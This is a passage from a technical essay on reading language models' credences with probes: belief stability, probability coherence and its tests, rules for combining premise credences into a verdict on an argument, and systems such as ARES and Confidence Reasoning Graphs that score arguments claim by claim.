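They wanted this estimate in order to measure how well a belief holds up alongside the model's other beliefs. A model might give the same reading to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo would then be more fragile. The idea comes from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who calls a belief stable if its probability stays above a threshold on the supposition of anything the agent does not disbelieve. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad turn this yes-or-no condition into a proportion:

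γ(P) = (number of x in X for which cr(P | x) > t) / (number of x in X)

X contains every other statement that the probe classifies as true or as neither true nor false. The threshold t is the lowest "true" score among the statements that the probe classifies as true. Suppose t is 0.5, X has five members, and the conditional readings for P are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. Four of the five readings are above 0.5, so the stability of P is 0.8.

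The experiments tested 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's statements about city locations, the uses of medicines and word meanings. This gave almost 30 million pairs of P and x.

| | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical mean stability | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Median distance from coherence | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.062 |
| Share of variation in stability explained by the reading for P alone (R²) | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

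The readings were almost never exactly coherent. In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs met all the conditions. Each pair has nine scores: true, false and neither for P, for x and for "Given x, P". A pair's distance from coherence is the root-mean-square change needed to turn its scores into the nearest coherent set, which is similar to Hess and Levine's measure of incoherence.

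Even a distance as small as 0.05 does not rule out an obvious contradiction. For example, the earlier readings were 0.8 and 0.6 for two premises and 0.7 for their conjunction. The nearest coherent set is 0.8, 0.65 and 0.65, and the root-mean-square change is √[(0² + 0.05² + 0.05²)/3], or about 0.04. Averaging over more scores can hide larger errors, since one score that is wrong by 0.15 among nine gives a distance of only 0.05. Extreme readings may also explain part of the good result for cities. A useful baseline would be the distance after shuffling the scores among statements.

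The conditional score also isn't the ratio in the rule for conditional credence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in each of two claims, x and P, and is certain that they are either both true or both false. The conditional credence in P given x is then 0.6/0.6 = 1. But under the labelling rule, "Given x, P" is true only in the 60% of cases where both claims are true, and neither true nor false in the other 40%, so its "true" score should be 0.6. Coherence in this three-valued system requires that the "true" score for "Given x, P" never exceed the "true" score for P alone. The score can therefore show that x undermines P, but not that x supports P, which is the relation an argument depends on.

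Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad say explicitly that their score differs from the standard ratio, and they also tested a method closer to it. A probe for "x and P" estimates the probability of all nine combinations of true, false and neither. When "neither" has no probability, the conditional credence is:

cr(P | x) = cr(x true, P true) / [cr(x true, P true) + cr(x true, P false)]

The two methods ranked beliefs similarly, with median correlations of 0.71 to 0.81, but most of the second method's stability scores were close to 1. The second method also gave different results for "x and P" and "P and x", although the order of a conjunction doesn't affect its probability. The "Given x, P" method was chosen as the main one partly for this reason.

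The reading for P alone explained less than half of the variation in stability. After accounting for that reading, the models still tended to agree on which beliefs were unusually fragile. Correlations were positive for 99.0% of pairs of models, though the median correlations were modest, between 0.23 and 0.31. According to the study, shared features of the statements or the probing method could produce this agreement even if the models' beliefs are not connected in similar ways.

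It is also unclear what stability measures, because most of the pairs must combine unrelated facts. Supposing that Surat is in India should not change anyone's credence that Oslo is in Norway, so a coherent agent would have a stability close to 1 for nearly all of these beliefs. The scores for medicines and words may be lower mostly because irrelevant text disturbs the readings, an effect that Schouten and colleagues found. The scores for P and for "Given x, P" also come from separately trained probes, so a mismatch between them may come from the probes rather than the model.

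Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad paired beliefs that had nearly the same reading but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true or false, then challenged it three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" After each challenge, they recorded the probability of the model's original answer. On average, this probability moved more for the less stable belief in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject.

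The effect was small, however. The median difference in movement was 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for words. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations, entirely below it in one, and included zero in the other 24. The measure also counts increases in the original answer's probability, so more movement does not always mean that the model became less likely to give that answer. The pairs were matched on the probe's reading, not on the probability of the model's first answer, so the less stable beliefs may have been ones where the model's output was less certain from the start.

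A support vector machine probe gave broadly similar results, but the mass-mean probe's readings departed further from coherence and were less consistently linked to behaviour. The link was also weaker in models without instruction tuning, possibly because the task was a conversation. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

### Pairwise and global coherence

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad tested each pair separately. Passing every such test would still not show that one probability distribution could produce all of a model's readings. Suppose a probe gives a reading of 0.5 to each of these claims:

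- The most effective daily dose of magnesium is 200 mg.
- The most effective daily dose of magnesium is 400 mg.
- The most effective daily dose of magnesium is 600 mg.

Suppose the readings are 0.5 for each of three claims, at most one of which can be true, and 0 for the conjunction of any two. Each pair is coherent on its own, because when two claims each have credence 0.5, their conjunction can have any credence from 0 to 0.5. But the credences in all three claims can't add up to more than 1, since the claims exclude each other, and here they add up to 1.5.

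Hess and Levine use the general test, which goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. The readings are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce them all. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes how to check this with a linear program, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions. A set of n true-or-false statements has up to 2ⁿ possible combinations of truth values. The program searches for a non-negative probability for each combination, such that the probabilities sum to 1 and reproduce every reading. If no solution exists, the readings are incoherent, and the program can also measure by how much.

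A full check is much more practical for a single short argument than for everything a model believes, because the number of combinations of true and false values doubles with each added statement. The migraine argument has four statements and so 16 combinations. Twenty statements have over a million, and listing every combination for the 1,200 or so city statements in the stability study would be infeasible.

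Even a full check requires readings taken under comparable conditions. *Revealed Rationality* recommends testing a model within one assigned role, because it is unclear why its probabilities in different roles should agree. The same problem arises for probes when the context changes. If a researcher reads the first premise at the start of a health column and the conclusion at the end, the two readings may be conditional on different text, so they could conflict even if the model is coherent.

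### What incoherence shows

Suppose a probe assigns 0.8 and 0.6 to two premises and 0.7 to their conjunction. These readings break the rules of probability, because a conjunction can't be more probable than either premise. The model might have no credences, the probe might measure its credences incorrectly, or the model might have incoherent credences, as people do.

People often break the rules of probability. In the conjunction fallacy, they judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts. When they assign probabilities to three or more mutually exclusive possibilities, the total tends to exceed 1. We still attribute degrees of belief to them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent. Incoherence alone is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks credences.

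When readings break the rules of probability, it is harder to tell whether the probe is faulty or the model is irrational. Matta and colleagues point out that a violation shows only that the model's beliefs are incoherent, the measurement doesn't reflect them, or both. They suggest testing the measurement separately by rewording the statements. If the readings stay the same under rewording but still break the rules, it is more likely that the beliefs are incoherent.

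Their own results show how difficult this is. They estimated one model's confidence by sampling 16 answers to each question and counting how many agreed. On 31% of two-step questions, the model appeared more confident about the whole question than about its second step alone, although getting the whole question right requires getting the second step right. They call this a failure of the model, but their estimates also changed by an average of 0.163 when they reworded a question, so their method failed the test that would have supported this conclusion. Sampling noise could cause many of the violations, because the share of agreeing answers in a sample of 16 has a standard error of about 0.125 when the true share is half.

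Probabilities taken from a model's answers have the same problem. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B about claims and their negations, whose probabilities should add up to 1. The sum was off by an average of 0.293 when they used the first token of the model's answer and 0.122 when they asked for a number. The first-token sums were too low on average and the stated ones too high, so at least one of these errors must come from how the model was asked, not from a single set of credences. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on a different rule and found a 4.5-fold range in coherence.

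Probes can also cause incoherence. The mass-mean probe was further from coherence than sAwMIL on the same models and statements, so some of its incoherence must come from the probe itself. A probe's readings also depend on its training labels. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) retrained probes after relabelling statements about invented places, medicines and words as true. Up to 32.7% of the true statements that the original probe had classified as true were no longer classified that way, even though the models and their activations had not changed. Relabelling statements about well-known fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom, had much less effect.

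A better test would look for the same violation across different probes, wordings and bets. The model probably has incoherent credences if well-made probes trained on different data all rate the conjunction of the magnesium premises above the second premise, rewording does not remove the pattern, and the model also chooses a bet on the conjunction over a bet on the second premise. If the pattern appears with only one probe or one wording, the probe is more likely to be at fault. If the readings change with every irrelevant sentence and don't predict the model's choices, it is reasonable to doubt that the model has a credence in the claim at all.

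## The arithmetic of combining credences into a verdict on an argument

Even if a model's readings were coherent and matched its credences, we would still have to combine them to judge an argument. The right way to combine them depends on what we want to know.

### Four questions about one argument

A verdict on the migraine argument could answer any of these questions:

- Are all three premises true?
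- If they are, does the conclusion follow?
- Is the conclusion true?
- Is the argument a good one?

The first and third questions can have different answers. If few migraine patients are deficient in magnesium, the second premise is false, but magnesium tablets might still reduce attacks, for example by acting as a drug in people who already get enough magnesium. A low credence in the premises therefore does not settle whether the conclusion is true.

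On the second question, an argument is deductively valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. The migraine argument is not valid, because deficiency might raise the risk of developing migraine even if tablets don't help people who already have it. Safety engineers often fill such gaps by adding the missing step as a premise. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for arguing that a system is safe, treats an informal argument as an approximation to a valid proof. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI. In one of its examples, three claims about the steps in taking an AI system offline imply a seven-day limit only when combined with a fourth claim that no delays occur between the steps.

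Whether an argument is good depends on how much its premises support its conclusion, as well as on how probable the premises and conclusion are. "Oral magnesium reduces attacks, therefore oral magnesium reduces attacks" is valid, and its premise is as probable as its conclusion, but it shouldn't persuade anyone. Barrett and colleagues describe measures of support that compare the credence in a claim before and after the evidence. If a model already has a credence of 0.95 in the conclusion because of remembered trials, and the premises raise it to 0.96, the conclusion is very probable but the argument has added little.

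### Sums, products and chains

The uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus the credence in it. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits this rule to Patrick Suppes, who proved it in 1966, and to Ernest Adams, who built a probability logic around it.

The rule follows from the earlier bounds for a conjunction of two claims, which extend to any number. The conclusion of a valid argument is true wherever all the premises are, so its credence must be at least as large as the credence that they are all true. If the credences in the premises are c₁, …, cₙ, then:

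max(0, 1 − Σᵢ(1 − cᵢ)) ≤ cr(all premises true) ≤ the smallest cᵢ

In general, no better lower bound on the conclusion's probability is available. Adams and Levine (1975) state in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that if a valid argument needs all of its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

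The rule holds only for valid arguments. In an example from Edgington's *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995), someone is 90% confident that Mary will get a higher test mark than John, and 80% confident that John will get a higher mark than Sue. They must then be at least 70% confident that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if they are instead 90% confident that Mary will beat John at tennis and 80% confident that John will beat Sue, they can have any credence that Mary will beat Sue, because a player can lose to someone weaker.

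If the premises are independent, the credence that all of them are true is the product of their credences. Adams and Levine point out that independence is an assumption about the world and does not follow from logic. They call an argument "deceptively deductive" if it is valid but gives no assurance about its conclusion without this assumption.

The chain rule holds whether or not the premises are independent:

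cr(A and B and C) = cr(A) × cr(B | A) × cr(C | A and B)

Each factor after the first is a conditional credence.

### A verdict on the migraine argument

The invented credences in the three premises were 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, so their uncertainties add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7. The credence that all three are true is therefore at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and it is at most 0.6, the lowest of the three credences. It is 0.3 if no two premises are ever false together, and 0.6 if the first and third premises are true whenever the second is. If the premises are independent, it is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.432.

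A credence in the conclusion requires two more numbers. Suppose the model's credence that oral magnesium reduces attacks is 0.85 if all the premises are true, and 0.5 if at least one is false. Writing j for the credence that all the premises are true:

cr(conclusion) = 0.85 × j + 0.5 × (1 − j)

| Relationship between the premises | j | Credence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts never overlap | 0.3 | 0.605 |
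| Independent | 0.432 | 0.651 |
| Doubts overlap as much as possible | 0.6 | 0.71 |

If the premises are independent, the conclusion is probably true even though at least one premise is probably false. The credence that the premises and the conclusion are all true is 0.85 × 0.432, or about 0.37. Reporting 0.43 or 0.37 as the credence in the conclusion would ignore every other reason magnesium might work.

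The range for the conclusion is narrower than the range for the premises because the conclusion is fairly probable whether or not all the premises are true. The table also simplifies by holding the 0.5 fixed. That figure is an average over the seven ways in which at least one premise could be false, and it could change if the relationship between the premises changed.

### How errors grow

Small doubts about individual premises add up quickly. Five independent premises with a credence of 0.9 each have a joint credence of 0.59. Barrett and colleagues found that, in a seven-component fragment of a safety argument, 95% confidence in the overall claim required 99.3% confidence in each component. The sum and product rules gave almost the same answer because they differ little when every doubt is small. Barrett and colleagues expect high confidence to be even harder to reach for full-length safety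 arguments.

Errors in the readings build up too. Take ten independent premises, each with a true credence of 0.9:

| Readings | Product |
|---|---|
| All correct at 0.9 | 0.35 |
| All too high, at 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Half at 0.95 and half at 0.85 | 0.34 |

Errors in opposite directions mostly cancel, but shared errors do not. Shared errors are likely because a single probe scores every premise of an argument, and the premises are often about one subject. If the probe responds to how often "magnesium" and "migraine" appear together, it may overrate every premise that contains both words.

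Long chains of reasoning add a further source of error if the readings are slightly incoherent. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, extends Adams's rule to this case. If a chain has n steps, each using up to m extra premises with an uncertainty of at most ε, and each step may break the sum rule by up to δ, then:

final uncertainty ≤ initial uncertainty + n(mε + δ)

For example, suppose an argument starts from a claim with credence 0.95 and has five steps, each with one extra premise at 0.98 and an incoherence of at most 0.01. The uncertainty of the last claim is then at most 0.05 + 5 × (0.02 + 0.01) = 0.2, so its credence should be at least 0.8.

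Splitting a claim more finely can also lower the product of the credences when the content stays the same. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in a claim, and we split it into five parts that are together equivalent to it. If the parts are independent and equally probable, each should get about 0.98, since 0.98⁵ is about 0.9. If a probe gives 0.9 for each part instead, the product is only 0.59. The arithmetic can't determine whether this result or the original 0.9 is wrong, since considering the parts separately might have exposed a real doubt.

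Overlapping claims cause a similar problem. If the premises include both "Many migraine patients are deficient in magnesium" and "A large share of migraine patients lack magnesium", each with a credence of 0.6, multiplying the credences gives 0.36. The correct joint credence is close to 0.6, because the claims are true or false together.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat et al., 2026) discusses this risk for a method that estimates whether an AI agent has completed a task. A language model splits "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims and gives each a confidence, and the method multiplies these confidences. In one case, the claims about the main objective had confidences of 0.93 to 0.96. Their product was 0.71, and further claims about data integrity and company policy reduced it to 0.58. The agent had succeeded, though one success doesn't show that 0.58 was too low.

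King and colleagues also compared several rules on the same sets of claims. These are the calibration errors (ECE, where lower is better) on two sets of tasks:

| Rule | Office tasks | Programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Lower bound (sum rule) | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Smallest confidence | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.51 | 0.25 |

The mean did badly because it lets high confidence in most claims offset low confidence in one that success requires. The product's good result is weaker evidence than it seems that the claims are independent. On the office tasks, the smallest confidence ranked successes above failures slightly better than the product did (AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.67), so the product's advantage was in the overall level of its estimates. Language models' stated confidence is often too high, so the product may have done well because wrongly assuming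 independence lowered its estimates.

### The preface paradox

The philosopher David Makinson described the preface paradox in 1965. An author has checked every statement in a book but admits in the preface that the book must contain mistakes. The author seems to believe each statement while also believing that at least one is false.

Credences remove the conflict. If the book has 300 independent statements and the author has a credence of 0.99 in each, the credence that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. Edgington argues that each combination of beliefs adds a little uncertainty, which explains why combining two usually seems harmless but combining hundreds does not. Without independence, if each statement has an uncertainty of 0.01, the sum rule guarantees no minimum credence above 0 that all of them are true once there are 100 statements. In the earlier lottery with 100 tickets,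 the credence that every ticket loses is exactly 0, since one ticket must win.

It is therefore normal to have a low credence that everything in a long document is true. This need not count against the document's conclusion, which may not depend on every statement. Adams and Levine give the example of a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people say they are Democrats. It would be unsafe to conclude that exactly 629 are Democrats, because one wrong answer could make that false. "At least 600 are Democrats" is much safer, since it would still be true if 29 of the 629 answers were wrong.

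A refined version of the sum rule allows for this redundancy:

u(conclusion) ≤ Σᵢ Eᵢ × u(premise i)

Eᵢ is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set of premises that includes premise i and whose removal would leave too few to establish the conclusion, or 0 if premise i is irrelevant. In the survey, that set must contain 30 of the 629 answers, so each has a weight of 1/30. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the uncertainty of "at least 600" is at most 629 × 0.01/30, or about 0.21, so its credence is at least 0.79 whether or not the errors are independent. "Exactly 629" depends on all 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1, so the upper bound on its uncertainty is 10, which is uninformative because uncertainty can't exceed 1.

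### The dispute over multiplying stages

Forecasters disagree about whether to estimate an event's probability by splitting it into many stages and multiplying their probabilities. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* criticises a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a probability of 50%, which made Trump's chance of winning about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

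Yudkowsky identifies three common mistakes in estimating an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. People use unconditional probabilities, when each stage's probability should be conditional on all the earlier stages having happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes almost any outcome look unlikely.

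Yudkowsky's other target was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and that there were no significant alternative routes to success. He accepted that it is hard to imagine vividly enough that several unlikely stages have already succeeded, and admitted that an early version of his estimate had so many "other" categories that they alone implied a 75% chance of failure. But he defended estimating in stages because it makes people think through each step, and because businesses predict how many customers will complete a purchase more accurately when they estimate each step separately.

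Both accept the chain rule but disagree about how well people can estimate conditional probabilities. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that even people who try to multiply conditional probabilities tend to get answers that are too low.

All three mistakes can arise with probes. A probe that reads each premise separately gives unconditional credences, and a list of premises leaves out other reasons for the conclusion. Calibration can produce middling readings. If 60% of the statements used for calibration are true and the probe barely distinguishes true from false, its calibrated readings will all be close to 0.6. Ten such readings multiply to about 0.006, even if the model is nearly certain of every premise.

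### Several arguments for one conclusion

Extra premises can only lower a product, but extra arguments can raise the credence in a conclusion. If two independent arguments would each establish the conclusion, and they succeed with probabilities s₁ and s₂, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)

Barrett and colleagues suggest that using several diverse arguments for one claim might make high overall confidence easier to reach. However, the arguments must not share weak points. For example, two arguments might both conclude that correcting magnesium deficiency would help many migraine patients, and both assume that many patients are deficient, a premise with a credence of 0.6. One adds that low magnesium triggers attacks by narrowing blood vessels, and the other that it does so by overexciting nerve cells. In this example, each mechanism has an independent credence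 of 0.8.

Each argument then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Treating them as independent gives a probability of 1 − 0.52² = 0.73 that at least one succeeds. That is impossible, because both need the shared premise, which has a probability of only 0.6. The correct probability is 0.6 × (1 − 0.2²), or about 0.58. Having two mechanisms makes it very likely that at least one is right, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how many patients are deficient.

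The same caution applies to evidence. Barrett and colleagues give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence E₂ adds to a first piece E₁ for a claim C:

cr(C | E₁ and E₂) / cr(C | E₁) = cr(E₂ | C and E₁) / cr(E₂ | E₁)

The second piece of evidence adds the most support when it would be surprising given the first alone, but expected if the claim is also true. Suppose the migraine argument gives its conclusion a credence of 0.65, and a trial then reports fewer attacks. Whether or not the premises are true, this result has a probability of 0.8 if magnesium works and 0.3 if it doesn't. Its overall probability was therefore 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.625, so the credence rises by a factor of 0.8/0.625 = 1.28, to 0.83.

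If a newspaper then describes the same trial, the credence should stay at 0.83, because the article was about as likely to appear whether or not magnesium works. Counting the article as a second trial would raise the credence to 0.93. A language model may have read hundreds of articles about one trial during training, so agreement among many remembered claims can be much weaker evidence than it looks.

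### Defeaters

Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a doubt about part of an argument. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types. An undermining defeater challenges the evidence for a claim, an undercutting defeater challenges the step from the evidence to the claim, and a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. In the migraine argument, each changes a different number:

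| New information | Change | Credence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.65 |
| Surveys of deficiency used an unreliable blood test (undermining) | Second premise falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Correcting a deficiency may not help people who already have migraine (undercutting) | Credence in the conclusion given the premises falls from 0.85 to 0.6 | 0.54 |
| A trial finds no benefit, a result four times as likely if magnesium doesn't work (rebutting) | Evidence counts directly against the conclusion | 0.32 |

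The trial should also reduce confidence in the premises, because they made a benefit more likely. The credence that all three are true falls from 0.43 to 0.31.

Defeaters are uncertain too. *Certus* (2025), a language for expressing confidence in safety arguments, gives each defeater its own level of confidence and checks that the defeater can lower confidence in the claim it attacks. Applying a defeater to a model's credence risks counting the same doubt twice. If the credence of 0.6 in the second premise already allows for unreliable blood tests, merely mentioning that possibility should not lower it. The credence should fall if we learn that the tests were unreliable and rise if we learn that they were sound.

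### Why separate readings are not enough

If the three migraine premises have credences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 when measured separately, their joint credence could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. The chain rule can give a single number, but it requires the credence in the second premise given the first, and in the third given the first two. If these were 0.7 and 0.95, the joint credence would be 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.53, and the credence in the conclusion would be 0.69. King and colleagues describe this method as a way to account for dependence between claims, but they did not use it. They warn that errors in the conditional estimates could make the result depend on the order of the claims. Researchers could test for this by repeating the calculation with the premises in different orders, since exact conditional credences would give the same joint credence each time.

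The step to the conclusion also needs a conditional credence, which can differ from the reading for "If the three premises are true, oral magnesium reduces attacks". In classical logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. With the earlier numbers, its probability is therefore 1 − 0.432 × 0.15, or about 0.94, although the conditional credence is 0.85. The statement can be probable because the premises are probably not all true. Adams and Levine excluded if-then statements from their results for a related reason, namely that conditional probabilities plausibly measure how probable such statements are.

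Another option is to put the premises in the prompt, tell the model to suppose they are true, and measure its credence in the conclusion. Results from Schouten and colleagues suggest that the measured credence shifts in the right direction, but that irrelevant text can shift it too. A control with unrelated premises of similar length would show how much of the shift to discount.

A direct reading of the conclusion, without the premises, provides a further check. If it were 0.65, it would agree with the calculation under independence. If it were 0.9, the credence in the conclusion when at least one premise is false would have to be:

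(0.9 − 0.85 × 0.432) / (1 − 0.432) ≈ 0.94

That is higher than the 0.85 that applies when all the premises are true, so the premises would count against the conclusion they are meant to support. This would suggest that at least one of the readings is wrong, or that the model's confidence in magnesium comes from somewhere other than this argument.

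## Systems that score arguments claim by claim

Several systems already split an argument into claims, give each claim a probability and compute a verdict. Most take the probabilities from a language model's stated confidence or its token probabilities, so they have the weaknesses of those measures. The verdict calculation doesn't depend on where the probabilities come from, so calibrated readings from a probe or lens could replace them. A few systems already score reasoning steps from activations.

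### Judging each step on sound premises only

A language model that checks a long chain of reasoning often accepts a step because it follows from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, propose a method called ARES to prevent this. ARES starts from base claims, each with a probability that the user supplies, and works through the claims derived from them:

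1. Keep each base claim with a probability equal to the one supplied.
2. Ask a language model how strongly the kept claims support the next claim.
3. Keep that claim with a probability equal to its score, and go on to the next.
4. Repeat the whole run many times and average each claim's scores.

In the main version, the language model picks one of seven labels, which range from "Very Likely" (1.0) to "Very Unlikely" (0) and include "Likely" (0.8) and "Neutral" (0.5).

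Here is a chain of three claims, with invented scores:

- Claim 1 (base claim, probability 0.6): Many migraine patients are deficient in magnesium.
- Claim 2: Supplements would correct a deficiency in many patients.
- Claim 3: Supplements would reduce attacks in many patients.

Suppose claim 2 scores 0.8 if ARES has kept claim 1 and 0.2 if it has not. Claim 3 then depends on which of the first two claims remain:

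| Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Chance of this combination | Score of claim 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.8 | 0.384 |
| Kept | Dropped | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.024 |
| Dropped | Kept | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.040 |
| Dropped | Dropped | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to about 0.45, which is the final score of claim 3. A judge that assumed the first two claims were true would have given claim 3 a score of 0.8.

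The number of combinations doubles with every claim, so ARES samples them. For m derived claims, all the averages will be within ε of their exact values with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of runs N satisfies:

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

With ten derived claims and both ε and δ set to 0.1, the bound requires 265 runs. Many runs repeat the same combination, so ARES can reuse earlier answers, and it needed 3% to 31% of the theoretical number of samples in practice. The bound covers only sampling error, so more runs don't correct the result if the language model misjudges a step.

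You and colleagues tested ARES on four datasets, using GPT-4o-mini for the scores. The table gives macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps:

| Dataset | ARES | Each step judged on all earlier claims | Whole chain judged at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (mathematics) | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.643 |
| DeltaBench (long chains of reasoning) | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.381 |
| ClaimTrees (synthetic logic) | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.628 |
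| CaptainCookRecipes (cooking steps) | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.530 |

ARES averaged 72.1%, and its largest advantage was on ClaimTrees. Each ClaimTrees problem gives rules for deriving one symbol from another but omits a rule that the chain uses, so every step from that point on is unsound. In one example, a step used a nonexistent rule to derive SG, and the next step correctly applied a real rule to SG. The whole-chain judge scored that second step 1, and ARES scored it 0. On 50-step chains, the best version of ARES still scored 0.89, compared with 0.39 for the whole-chain judge.

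You et al. built the last two datasets to contain errors that spread to later steps. On PRMBench, a plain language-model judge did as well as ARES, and on DeltaBench, ARES's advantage over judging each claim from all earlier ones was well within the margin of error. When the much smaller Qwen3-4B supplied the scores, ARES came first only on ClaimTrees. ARES therefore seems most useful when an argument is long, its later steps depend on its earlier ones, and the model can judge single steps well.

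Internal readings could be used in ARES in two places. A probe's readings of the premises could replace the supplied probabilities, which most of the experiments set to 0.95. Conditional readings, taken with only the kept claims in the prompt, could replace the seven labels. Weiqiu You and colleagues tried something close to the second option by taking scores from a process reward model, a language model with an added classifier trained to mark reasoning steps as right or wrong. ARES raised this model's macro-F1 from 0.594 to 0.733 on ten-step ClaimTrees problems but didn't help on mathematics or recipes.

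ARES leaves a dropped claim out instead of supposing it false, so its score would not be a credence even with perfect readings. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in a premise, and its credence in the conclusion is 0.8 if the premise is true and 0.2 if it is false. Its overall credence in the conclusion should then be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. When ARES drops the premise, the model uses that overall credence, so the score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.56 ≈ 0.70. Computing a credence would require adding the negation of each dropped premise to the prompt.

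### Scoring steps from activations

In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) already use internal readings in this way. They train a small transformer to estimate the credibility of each reasoning step from a frozen language model's internal states as the model writes the step. The system can sample several versions of a step and continue from the highest-scoring one. *HSRM* (2026) records the residual stream just before each break between steps and turns the sequence into one score for the whole solution. This takes little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations while writing.

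These scores could be used to calculate the probability that a whole argument is correct. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) scores a chain of steps with the chain rule, multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct given that all the earlier ones are. A probe applied partway through a solution should suit this rule fairly well, because its output already depends on the preceding text. It would still need training on steps whose predecessors were all correct. Otherwise, a low score might reflect an earlier mistake, and the product would count that mistake twice.

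Such a probe is also worth comparing with simpler methods, which may capture everything it gets from the activations. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses ordinary probes as baselines alongside scores from output logits, and picks the best of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers separately for each dataset. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) credits a probe with using information in the hidden states only if it meets a set margin, and counts a smaller difference as a failure even when it is statistically distinguishable from zero. All these probes learn from labels for correct and incorrect reasoning, so they estimate whether a step is right, which may differ from whether the model believes it.

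### Splitting success into necessary claims

ARES is given its list of claims, whereas King and colleagues' Confidence Reasoning Graphs also generate the list. They start from the claim that an AI agent accomplished its task. A language model can split a claim into parts that are each necessary and together sufficient for it, or restate it in terms specific to the task. For a programming task, the model might split success into "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced", then restate the first part as "the modified loop processes every intended index exactly once".

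The model next attaches evidence from the record of the agent's actions to each final, or "leaf", claim. It labels the evidence as supporting the claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. A separate prompt for each leaf elicits a probability that the claim is true, and the verdict is the product of these probabilities.

The product rule assumes that the leaf claims are independent given the record, which is weaker than assuming they are independent outright. For example, an agent that skips its tests is more likely both to leave the bug in place and to introduce new ones, but the record shows whether it skipped them. Only the doubts that remain after reading the record have to be unrelated. A language model that misreads the record could still make the same error about several claims.

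The splitting can produce unnecessary parts. King and colleagues had three language models check the graphs that Qwen-3.8 27B produced for office tasks. Depending on the judge, only 42% to 64% of the parts were necessary for the claim above them. An unnecessary part lowers the product without making success less likely.

They tested the method on 2,094 agent runs. These are the results with Qwen-3.8 27B, compared with asking the same model directly for the probability of success:

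| Tasks | Success rate | ECE, direct | ECE, graph | AUROC, direct | AUROC, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Office work | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Long tasks with supplied skills | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The graphs greatly improved calibration but not the ability to distinguish successes from failures. Their Brier scores were 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24. A forecaster who gave every run the average success rate for its type of task would have scored about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25. The method is mainly useful to someone who has no labelled runs and so doesn't know those averages. It costs $0.04 to $0.07 per run.

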